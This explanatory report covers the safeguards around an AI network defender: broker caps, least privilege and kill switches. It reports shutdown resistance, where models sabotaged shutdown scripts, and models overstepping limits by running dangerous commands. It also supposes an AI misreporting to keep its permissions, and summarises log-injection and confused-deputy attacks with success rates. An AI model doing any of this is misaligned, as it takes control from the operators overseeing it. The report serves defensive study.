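Under the matrix, an AI that reads text an attacker might have written should stay at level 2 or below for costly or irreversible actions. A network defender nearly always reads such text, because intruders can plant it in the logs. The matrix allows a higher level if the firm narrows the AI's limits instead, for example by restricting which systems it can change. At the example firm, the caps and the list of permitted hosts therefore justify letting the AI isolate laptops without asking.

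A fixed level also ignores the time of day, which made a large difference in the threshold calculation. By day, needlessly isolating the file server in the example intrusion might cost $100,000 because 400 people lose their files. If an analyst answers in five minutes, acting sooner might prevent only $20,000 of damage, so the AI should act alone only if it is more than 83% sure. At night, with few people working and nobody answering the page, a needless isolation might cost $10,000 and acting alone might prevent $400,000 of damage, so the threshold drops to about 2%.

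The firm could handle this with a time limit on the approval request. If no analyst answers within ten minutes between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the broker may approve isolating one server until 7 a.m., provided that type of alert was usually right in the log-only trial. The firm should demand much more than 2% certainty, because its cost estimates are rough. It should also exclude domain controllers, as its policy already does. With this exception, an intruder who captured the AI could cut off one more server overnight. The broker should send the page and time the ten minutes itself, because a captured AI could claim it had asked and received no answer.

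## How attackers can use the defender's access

An intruder who captures an AI defender gains all the authority the firm has given it. An intruder can also exploit that authority without capturing the AI, by planting text that misleads it or setting off alarms so that it disconnects healthy machines. The AI then acts with its own valid credentials, so checking its identity doesn't help.

### The confused deputy

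A "confused deputy" is a trusted program tricked into using its rights for somebody who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrote it, even though the customer had no right to change it.

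Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would write with that token instead of its own general permission. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

The same idea protects an AI defender that answers employees' questions. Suppose an employee who isn't allowed to read the sign-in logs asks it which systems a manager logged in to last night. The AI can read those logs, but if it searches with a token limited to the employee's rights, the search fails. This solution works less well when the AI is responding to an intrusion. If it isolates a laptop without being asked, there is no requester whose rights it can use, so it has to use its own.

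A confused deputy can also be hard to notice. In one hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these changes and payments appear to be a trusted agent's permitted actions, which delays detection.

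### Instructions planted in logs

Prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input so that the system treats it as an instruction. Intruders can easily get such text to a network defender, because the logs it reads record much of what they send. The text could be a username typed at a login page, a requested web address, a file name or the subject of an email.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested the effect of text planted in log records on GPT-4o-mini acting as a security operations centre (SOC) assistant. The model labelled the records, summarised them or recommended a response. They assumed the attacker had no credentials and could only send traffic to the organisation's public services. Each test included 120 records of attacks, such as attempts to break into a database, with the planted text added to one field.

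Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless, but false claims to be a security manager worked for 68% of the attacks when the assistant had no protection. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict made 96% of summaries leave out the attack or play it down. Almost none of those summaries explicitly called the attack benign, so a program searching for that label would have missed nearly all of them.

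Pandey and Bhujang tried three simple defences. The table shows the success rate of whichever type of planted text worked best against each.

| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, and filtering out suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, and allowing only fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

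Across all types of planted text and all tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 27% without a defence to 12% with fixed answers. But that average includes a type of text that never worked, and an intruder can choose the most effective type. Fixed answers give limited protection because the planted text has already influenced the model by the time it chooses an answer.

GPT-4o-mini had no tools in that earlier experiment, so the worst outcome was bad advice. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models the ability to read cloud logs and run commands, which an agent that repairs software might have. Anyone who can trigger an application error can often put text in such logs, because error messages tend to include the input that caused them. Shah planted 32 commands in logs and error reports and tested each one five times per model. The test software recorded the models' commands without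 executing them.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it despite an instruction not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model matters, and these models date from 2024 to early 2026, so current ones may do better. But recognising an attack didn't always keep a model from doing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but in 31 trials it ran dangerous commands of its own. In one case, Gemini removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

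An intruder's chance of success also depends on the goal. Triggering a command takes only one successful attempt. If every attempt had an independent 8.8% chance, as the average for Claude Opus 4.6 might suggest, an intruder who made five attempts would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once. Hiding an intrusion is harder because every record that reveals it has to get past the model. Even at the 68% rate, the chance of that happening with five separate records would be about 15%. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. One obvious text failed against GPT-4o in all five trials, while another, disguised as a standard repair procedure, worked in all five. If the AI summarises many records together, one planted line might hide them all.

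At the example firm, the AI defender has no tool for running commands, and the broker rejects any action that isn't on its list. Planted text could still lead the AI to isolate the wrong laptop, which an analyst can reverse, or to overlook a compromised one. To reduce the risk of a missed attack, the firm could let the AI raise the priority of an alert but never close a severe one by itself. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend that a model should advise doing nothing only if a program can check the evidence. Under the firm's rule, analysts would have to look at every severe alert, including those the AI had correctly judged harmless.

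### Attacks on learned defenders

The reinforcement-learning defenders in the CAGE contests don't read text, so an attacker can't plant instructions for them but can still look for behaviour they handle badly. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find such behaviour. The model read a summary of earlier attacks and proposed a strategy, which a second model turned into a program. The program attacked the defender in a simulator, and the results became the first model's reward. The team trained a separate attacker against each defender.

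The losses of four CAGE 4 defenders rose to an average of 628% above their usual level. In another simulator, CyberWheel, the defender's score fell from 4,575 to 36. One attacker learned to give up on a host after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys. Another concentrated on hosts where it already had administrator rights.

These percentages measure changes in score, not in the number of successful break-ins. They also don't show that the attacker has to study the defender. H-MARL Expert, one of the two reference defenders, lost 133 points against the standard attacker and 850 against the trained one. Rice and colleagues wrote an untrained attacker by hand that took over hosts faster and spent more of its time disrupting them. H-MARL lost 843 points to it. Part of that loss came from the attacker being more destructive, not from the defence being worse, but both results suggest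 that a defender's score against one fixed opponent is a poor guide to how it would do against others.

More permissions would probably not have helped, since these defenders could already restore the hosts in their zones. Testing them against many kinds of attacker would at least expose the weakness before deployment. Masukawa and colleagues propose using attackers like theirs to train stronger defenders, but didn't try it. A real intruder would need a copy of the defender to practise on, which is easier to get if the defender is a commercial product.

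### Provoking the defender into isolating healthy machines

Attackers could already turn automatic blocking against its owner in the 1990s. Some intrusion detection systems could change a router's filters to block any address that appeared to be attacking. Because senders fill in their own address on network traffic, an attacker could forge an attack that seemed to come from the organisation's own name servers, and the system would then block those servers. A system that could only close suspicious connections did much less harm when fooled. Routers also had room for a limited number of filters, so an attacker could use them all up with fake attacks before starting a real one.

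More recent security products have deleted their owners' data in response to harmless input. Bar and Cohen (2023), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, found a 15-character sequence that Microsoft Defender treated as malware. When they sent it to a web server in an ordinary request, the server wrote it to a log, and Defender deleted the log. By submitting the sequence through a website's form, they could make Defender or Kaspersky's product delete the website's entire database. The attack didn't work on products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne. Bar and Cohen work for SafeBreach, which sells tests of security products.

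Microsoft's first fix stopped only some of these attacks. In a follow-up, Bar (2024) showed that visiting a malicious website could make Defender delete the browser's history database. *Aikido Turning EDRs to Malicious Wipers* (Yair, 2022) had already shown that even a user without administrator rights could make security software delete system files and leave the machine unable to start. The attack exploited the gap between the software checking a file and deleting it. In each case, the security software was a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its right to delete almost anything. If it had only been able to quarantine files, most of the damage would have been reversible, though quarantining a website's database would still take the site offline.

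An intruder could similarly provoke the example firm's AI defender by running a well-known attack tool on a laptop so that the AI isolates the laptop, or by entering wrong passwords for an employee until the AI disables the account. Some models run dangerous commands even without provocation. In Shah's tests, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% of trials with harmless logs.

Better evidence requirements can prevent much of this. Failed logins show that somebody is attacking an account, not that they have taken it over, so blocking their source is usually better than disabling the account. A network alert about a laptop is easier to fake than a record from the laptop's own sensor. If the AI needs both before it isolates the laptop, an outsider can't trigger isolation with forged traffic alone. An intruder who fakes the sensor's records probably controls the laptop already, in which case isolating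 it isn't a mistake. The requirement could also protect an intruder who has silenced the sensor, so a sensor that stops reporting should raise an alert.

If an intruder provokes the AI, the broker's caps limit the harm to 20 laptops at once, as they would if the intruder had captured the AI. But an intruder can use up the caps, like the filters on those early routers. An intruder who provokes five isolations at three in the morning can attack a sixth laptop knowing that the AI can't isolate it for the rest of the hour.

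Instead of raising the cap, the firm could have the broker page an analyst after the third isolation in an hour. This gives the analyst time to wake up before the AI reaches the cap.

### Captured tools and consoles

In 2020 intruders used a monitoring product to enter thousands of networks. The product, SolarWinds' Orion, tracked the health of servers and network equipment and often held administrator credentials for the systems it monitored. The intruders broke into SolarWinds and hid malicious code in Orion updates that the company signed and distributed from March. Up to 18,000 organisations installed them. The code contacted the intruders, who then chose which victims to pursue. The US government later found that they had gone further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

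Orion mostly needed only to read data from the systems it monitored, but its credentials often allowed much more. Read-only credentials would have limited what the intruders could do from the Orion server. A firewall that let the server contact only the systems it monitored would have stopped the hidden code from receiving commands over the internet. Neither precaution would have prevented the organisations from installing the malicious update, because it carried SolarWinds' genuine signature.

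The Kaseya attack of July 2021 needed far less follow-up work. Service providers used Kaseya's VSA software to manage their customers' computers, and its program on each computer could install software with full system rights. The criminal group REvil exploited flaws in the providers' VSA servers and used those programs to install ransomware. The attackers put the ransomware in VSA's working folders, which Kaseya had told customers to exempt from antivirus scans. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached about 60 of its direct customers and, through them, up to 1,500 businesses.

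VSA needed the right to install software to be useful, but the providers could have reduced the harm by requiring a second person to approve any installation on many customers' computers at once. That check would have had to run outside the VSA server, because the attackers controlled the server.

The intruder who wiped Stryker's devices in March 2026 also used a normal function of a management tool. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that the security company Check Point attributed the attack to Handala, a group linked to Iran. CISA wants a second administrator to approve device wipes and changes to scripts and administrators' roles in the tool. That rule wouldn't cover the Global Administrator account the intruder created, because that role belongs to the cloud directory, so the firm needs a similar rule there.

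The intruders who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes Binance's report on the incident. In June, an engineer downloaded a malicious developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the engineer's computer and reset the credentials, but the intruders had already learned who else worked on the company's wallets. In September, they lured a second engineer into a fake recruitment process and sent a coding test containing malware.

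On 20 October the intruders used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

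In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the hack and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool may not have been a network defender, and its role in the attack depends on its permissions. If it acted with its own rights for anyone at an engineer's computer, it was a confused deputy. If it used only that engineer's rights, it may have just made an ordinary intrusion faster.

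The case also shows the limits of containment. Binance responded correctly to the first infection, but the intruders still had what they had learned from it. After the second infection, Binance had nine days to notice that somebody had taken over the developers' systems. Once the transfers began, no analyst could have approved or refused each one in time, so the transfer service itself would have needed a limit on how much could leave. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials.

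### How much each safeguard reduces the harm

Suppose the example firm had instead given its AI defender full use of the EDR console, including the right to run scripts on every host. The table shows what would happen if the firm then added only one safeguard. The broker would apply the fixed rules, hold the console's credential in place of the AI, and require an analyst's approval for scripts.

| Safeguard | Planted command for a domain controller | Planted text that hides an intrusion | False alarms about all 400 laptops | Stolen AI credential |
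|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intruder may gain the directory | Intruder may go unnoticed | Up to 400 isolated | Control of every host |
| Filtering log text | Less likely to work | Less likely to work | No change | No change |
| Least privilege: only isolating laptops | AI can't run it | No change | Up to 400 isolated | Up to 400 laptops isolated |
| Fixed rules | Analyst has to approve it | No change | Up to 20 isolated | Up to 20 laptops isolated without approval |

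Least privilege prevents the worst outcomes however the intruder deceives the AI. Shah makes the same argument for read-only agents but didn't measure the effect. The instruction not to carry out fixes is weaker, because the models in that test could still run commands, and Llama often did. Least privilege doesn't prevent isolations that an intruder provokes, though, because the AI needs the same permission for justified ones, so the firm also needs the broker's caps.

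Filtering is the only one of these safeguards that helps against a hidden intrusion, and it is the least reliable. When Shah ran the 32 planted commands through commercial filters, Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none. An open-source filter caught one and also flagged a harmless log. All of them recognised the same commands outside the logs, so the surrounding log entries apparently disguised them. The simple phrase filter that Pandey and Bhujang used did better, but still let through 35% of the most effective attacks on summaries.

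A filter can also destroy evidence. Planted text is itself a sign of an intruder, because an employee has little reason to type orders to an AI into the username field of a login page. The firm should give the AI the filtered copy, keep the original record and alert an analyst whenever the filter removes something.

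## Control over many critical systems, and the power to switch the defender off

The example firm's policy lets its AI defender isolate at most 20 laptops at once. If 10,000 firms used the same product with the same cap, a single fault could cut off 200,000 people, even though each defender stayed within its limit.

### One defender for thousands of networks

Firms may unknowingly depend on the same vendor's cloud service to send orders, the same language model to assess alerts, or the same default settings to determine which actions need no approval. Prinos and Brush report that six EDR vendors (Microsoft, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro and Sophos) together have 57.7% of the enterprise market. A fault in one vendor's software would normally leave the others' products working. But if several vendors built their AI on the same model, planted text that worked against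 one product might work against all of theirs.

Sharing a component doesn't necessarily make failures more frequent, but it makes them happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of a mistaken mass isolation. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms suffer one in a typical year, and the number almost never exceeds 30. If all the firms depend on the same faulty component, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 fail at once in about one year in 100 and none fail in the others. That one year is much worse than 100 years with 10 failures each, because the firms all need the same technicians and their customers can't turn to a competitor that is still working.

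A large vendor has advantages too. It sees attacks on many customers, so it may recognise a new attack sooner, and it can afford far more testing than a firm with 424 hosts.

A cap at each firm can't detect a fault that affects many firms, so the vendor needs a cap of its own. For example, it could suspend automatic isolation if more than 1% of its customers reached their caps within an hour. A fast-spreading worm would also trigger the suspension, just when customers most needed isolation. Someone at the vendor would then have minutes to decide, for every customer, whether to lift the suspension.

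A failure at a shared provider can also disable the tools for managing it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, had an outage in November 2025. According to a commentator in Security Magazine, its status page went down too, and the communication breakdown helped lead its staff to misidentify the cause at first.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a routine CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike caused this disruption just by sending its customers a data file, without isolating a host or running a command.

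CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a data file could do this. The company's Falcon sensor includes a driver that runs in the Windows kernel and loads early in start-up, so it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. Each new version of the sensor goes through Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out files of detection rules, which the sensor's Content Interpreter reads. CrowdStrike classes these files as configuration data, not code. The tests use the rule files current at the time, so they can't cover files that CrowdStrike writes later.

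The failure developed over five months:

1. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a template for rules about named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20.
2. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read the missing field. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they caused no trouble.
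3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in field 21. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC. The program that checks rule files approved them, because it too assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs.
4. The next time Windows notified the driver about a named pipe, the interpreter looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It took whatever came next in memory as an address and tried to read from it, but the address was invalid.
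5. An ordinary program that made this mistake would have crashed by itself. The driver was in the kernel, so Windows stopped the whole machine.

A check that the requested entry was within the list would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike added one six days later.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that already had it. Many crashed again during start-up, before they could download a corrected file. Somebody had to start each one in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to enter a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had also crashed. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

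At the example firm, two technicians spending ten minutes on each machine would take about 35 hours to repair all 424 hosts. They would have to start with the domain controllers, since nobody could log in normally without them. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux and macOS machines didn't use the faulty file and kept working. A firm that ran its broker on Linux could still have used it, though a faulty Linux update would disable the broker and leave the Windows machines working.

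### Staged updates and the Windows kernel

CrowdStrike now releases each new set of rules to a small group of machines, watches their telemetry, and then either moves on to a larger group or withdraws the rules. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. Before the failure, they could delay new versions of the sensor but not new rules.

If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But releasing updates this way makes the other 99% wait for new detection rules, possibly during the attack the rules are meant to detect.

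Staging works best for faults that appear immediately. The sensor had lacked the field since February, but this caused no trouble in several deployments because no rule had used the field. A new AI model could likewise pass every stage and then fail on a kind of log entry that no early customer had. An intruder who found text to plant that worked on the new model could also wait to use it until every customer had the model.

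Microsoft has begun to let security products run outside the kernel. In 2025 it offered selected vendors a private preview of the necessary interfaces and required members of its antivirus partner programme to release their updates in stages. It also added a recovery feature that lets a Windows machine download a repair after repeatedly failing to start, which could have prevented many of the visits technicians made in July 2024.

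The move out of the kernel was incomplete in 2026, when the sensors described in *Mutate to Bypass* still received notifications from the kernel. CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that significant work remained before Windows could support a strong security product without a kernel driver. Competition also complicates the move, because Microsoft sells its own EDR product. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission to give other security vendors the same access to Windows that its own products have, so it can't easily remove its rivals from the kernel and stay there itself.

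Moving a security product out of the kernel reduces the damage a crash can do, but it doesn't reduce the product's authority. A sensor that runs as an ordinary program can still isolate a laptop or delete a file on command from its console. If an AI defender has access to that console, the move therefore does little to limit the harm from a mistaken or malicious command.

### Hospitals, power plants and the packaging line

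Taking an office laptop off the network usually makes it harmless. But disconnecting many of the computers in hospitals, power plants and factories can cause harm, because equipment or people depend on the messages they send.

If a defender isolates a hospital computer that passes alarms from an intensive-care bed to the nurses' station, the nurses may stop receiving them even though the bedside monitor still works. Isolating the server that holds brain scans could delay stroke treatment. After the CrowdStrike failure, researchers at the University of California San Diego found signs of disruption at 759 US hospitals, about a third of those they monitored.

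In a power plant, separate controllers usually run the machinery, and operators watch and adjust it from workstations. The controllers may keep working after a defender isolates a workstation, but the operator can no longer see a rising temperature or respond to it. Leaving an intruder connected can be just as dangerous. In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers meant to prevent explosions and toxic leaks at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

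Isolation is also very different from an industrial emergency stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes safety systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers design such a system to bring a particular process to a safe state, for example by closing a fuel valve. Host isolation only stops messages, and the process continues in whatever state it was in.

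In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these systems, and that people should remain responsible for safety. They prefer designs that send data out of the industrial network to the AI, so that the AI doesn't need permanent inbound access. They also want the equipment to keep operating safely if the AI fails.

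This advice still allows an AI defender to read copies of a plant's network records and warn its operators. It is harder to reconcile with automatic containment, because cutting a connection may also affect the plant's safety. The defender can't judge this from the network records alone, because it would also need to know what the equipment is doing at that moment.

The example firm's packaging line shows how a narrower action can help. The workstation sends the controllers the speed, sealing temperature and label for each product. If the intruder on the file server tried to connect to the workstation, the AI defender could ask for the workstation's switch port to be closed. But if the controllers are behind the same port, the line might stop with a heated sealing bar pressed against a package, or keep running while the operator's screen no longer responded. The firewall block that the production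 manager can approve would cut only the connection to the office network, so the line would keep running on its current settings but receive no new orders.

Staff should test this block while the line is idle and again during a slow shift. If it causes no trouble, the firm could have the broker apply it automatically, using a fixed rule with no AI involved, whenever an office machine tries to connect to the workstation in an unusual way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to consider alternatives to AI agents for repetitive tasks, because the alternatives may be less risky.

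Someone also has to be willing to order the shutdown. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, commenting in Security Magazine on CISA's advice about outages, wants organisations to define clearly who may shut down network access and to protect the people who make that decision. A production manager who expects to lose their job over a needless stoppage may wait too long.

### Tamper protection and the disabling key

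Intruders often try to stop the security software on a host before they start ransomware. Some install a genuine but flawed driver from another company and exploit it to stop the security software from inside the kernel. Vendors therefore build in tamper protection, which prevents even the host's administrator from turning the software off. Microsoft's version ignores attempts to change protected Defender settings from the host. CrowdStrike can require a code from its console before anyone removes Falcon.

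Tamper protection moves the off switch from the host to the console. An intruder who takes over the console can therefore misuse or disable the defender, and an owner who loses access to the console can't control the defender or turn it off. In July 2024, owners had to delete one of the sensor's files, an action that looks like an attack. They could do this because the driver doesn't run in safe mode. Ransomware groups have used safe mode for the same reason, so a vendor that blocked this method for intruders would also have blocked it for technicians.

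An owner can avoid much of this conflict by having separate switches for the AI defender and the software beneath it. The table shows how the example firm could arrange them.

| What the firm stops | Who can stop it, and how | What keeps working | What an intruder would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI defender's actions | Any analyst on duty, by removing the AI's key from the broker's register | Sensors, alerts, the vendor's automation and analysts' own responses | Slower containment |
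| Every action by the broker | Two people, by cancelling its credentials in the identity service | Sensors, alerts, the vendor's automation and the console | Slower containment, with no AI requests possible even after approval |
| The vendor's automatic responses | A security administrator, in the console | Sensors, alerts and the AI defender | No fast containment beyond the AI's caps |
| The sensor on one host | An administrator with a code from the console | Network records | A host that defenders can barely see and can't isolate through EDR |

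Stopping the AI should be easy, because a needless stop only means that people respond to attacks without it for a while. One analyst should be able to stop it in seconds, from an account that the AI can't disable without approval. Removing sensors should be difficult, because an intruder gains much more from that than from stopping the AI. The firm should keep a few removal codes offline in case the console fails, as it does with the passwords for its emergency accounts.

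If a vendor runs the AI from its cloud, the firm needs its own way to switch the AI off. The firm could cancel the AI's permissions in its directory without waiting for the vendor's help desk, although access tokens issued earlier might keep working for up to an hour. Routing every request through the firm's own broker would remove that delay.

#### Hosts that are isolated when the defender stops

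Switching off the AI defender doesn't reconnect the laptops it has isolated, because the sensor on each laptop maintains the block. This is usually better, since an intruder could otherwise reconnect every compromised laptop with a single command to stop the defender.

But if the AI has isolated healthy laptops by mistake, stopping it leaves their users offline. If the broker enforces the policy's 12-hour limit and the firm has stopped the broker, the laptops stay isolated until somebody releases them. The firm therefore needs a current list of isolated hosts outside the broker, and an analyst who can release them from the console with a separate account. The firewall's own timer should end the block on the packaging line, so that the line doesn't stay blocked until an analyst remembers to release it.

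Removing a sensor from an isolated host is riskier. Depending on the product, this might reconnect the host or leave it blocked by filters that nobody can remove remotely. The firm should test this on a spare laptop before having to do it during an incident.

### Stopping an AI agent that exceeds its task

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents do what nobody told them to do. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies add that they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI systems.

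The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. They don't count actions caused by prompt injection as uninstructed. If the example firm's AI defender tried to isolate a domain controller because an intruder had planted an order in a log, that would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but if it did so by its own reasoning, against the firm's policy, it would be a control incident. The analyst on duty can't tell which has happened when the request arrives, so the first response should be the same in both cases.

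NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly. They also want a written policy for responding to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. For example, the firm's broker could suspend the AI after three requests in an hour for actions outside its permissions. That rule would stop a misbehaving AI at night, when nobody is watching, but an intruder could also switch off the defender by planting text that makes it send three forbidden requests. The broker should therefore page an analyst whenever it suspends the AI, and the firm should leave its vendor's automatic containment running.

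An off switch fails if the agent can continue somewhere else. The agencies advise operators to find and restrict persistence mechanisms, the ways an agent could keep running or return after a shutdown. Operators should watch especially for channels that would let the agent copy its model or run it unmonitored, and should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The example firm's AI has few places to hide anything because it can't run commands on a host. If it had full use of the EDR console, it could leave a scheduled program on any of the 424 machines, and the firm would have to search them all to be confident that the AI had stopped.

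Monitoring has a similar weakness if the monitors are also AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain an agent. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. The firm's defender is easier to watch. It may run many searches, but it can take so few kinds of action that a simple program can check each action and a person can read the whole list every morning.

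#### Custody of the logs

An investigator needs to know what the AI agent saw, what it asked for and who stopped it. NIST, NSA and CISA treat collecting and retaining evidence as a separate practice. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, such as a virtual machine that the operator deletes after one task. Deleting the machine removes anything the agent has hidden there, but it also destroys the agent's working notes, so the machine has to send its records elsewhere as it runs.

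Like the AI, the analysts who supervise it at the example firm should be unable to delete those records, because an analyst may want to hide a careless approval. A manager outside the SOC could be allowed to shorten the retention period. The six-agency guidance also recommends quarantining requests to delete logs, according to jcmunera, a personal blog. Somebody can then examine a request before any logs are deleted. The log store's administrator could still destroy records, so a daily copy that nobody can alter for a fixed period is worth keeping.

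#### Restarting the defender

The agencies want operators to verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume. Johnson adds that senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. For a network defender, this requirement suits restarting better than stopping, because an analyst who had to wake an executive before stopping the AI would lose valuable time. Before restarting the AI, the firm should find out why it exceeded its task, replace its keys and repeat the situation in a test. The firm will be under pressure to hurry if the AI was responding to a real intrusion when the analyst stopped it.

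### Whether a defender has reason to keep its access

These precautions assume that an AI might act against its owner's limits. Some AI safety researchers argue that this could result from the task itself, without malice or malfunction. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to run, acquiring resources and preventing others from changing the goal. This argument applies closely to an AI told to keep a network secure. The AI would probably stop fewer intrusions if it lost the right to isolate servers, and it would stop none if somebody switched it off. It also has a reason to distrust an order to stop, because intruders want to switch it off too.

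Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised agents in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for each state. In a simple case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or keep its access and choose among *n* other final states. Assume that it cares only about where it ends up, and that the rewards of the states are independent random numbers from the same distribution. Each of the *n* + 1 states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best choice is to keep access with probability

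*n* / (*n* + 1).

With nine other states, that is 90%. The theorems are more general and don't need independent rewards. Under their conditions, if you swap any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions favour the choice that leaves more options open.

The proof doesn't show that a real defender would resist shutdown. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and a large enough penalty for unauthorised access would make giving up that access the better choice. Training doesn't produce optimal agents either, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to many agents that aren't optimal. The extension applies when changing a setting, such as the goal, could redirect the agents towards many different outcomes.

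CAGE 4's scoring shows how a developer could accidentally leave out a penalty for holding permissions. Without that penalty, training never teaches a defender to give up a permission. This is harmless in the simulator, where no action changes a defender's permissions. The same scoring would be more dangerous for an agent that could request access, create credentials or persuade an administrator.

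Language models have sometimes behaved as Omohundro's argument predicts. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that a script would shut down their machine. Several models sabotaged the script to finish the tasks, in some conditions up to 97% of the time. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so to get the solution to their test. Both cases are weaker evidence that an AI would accumulate access for later use, because the models were trying to complete a task they already had. That difference may matter less for a network defender, since its task never ends.

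#### Dividing goals, access and renewal

The argument is strongest when a single agent has a lasting goal and controls the means of pursuing it. An organisation can separate the goal from the means. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues for AI services that perform bounded tasks with limited time and resources, rather than a single agent with an open-ended goal. At the example firm, managers decide what the defender works on, the identity service issues the broker's credentials, a named manager renews the permissions every 90 days, and any analyst on duty can stop the AI. The firm could also start a fresh copy of the AI for each alert and judge it only on that investigation, so that it would gain little from having more access next month.

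If the AI tried to gain the right to isolate servers without approval, it couldn't grant itself that right, because changing the broker's rules takes two people. It would have to find a flaw in the broker or the identity service. Dividing control helps here only if such flaws are rare and somebody notices the attempt, and capable models are good at finding flaws. Keeping the broker small and giving the AI no other route to it therefore matters more than who the approvers are.

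The AI could also influence the people who decide whether to renew its permissions. It might describe weak alerts as urgent in the weeks before a renewal, or leave its mistaken isolations out of its reports. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone if its training rewarded reports that people approved of. The manager who renews the permissions should therefore rely on the broker's log, the analysts' own judgements and rehearsed attacks with a known answer.

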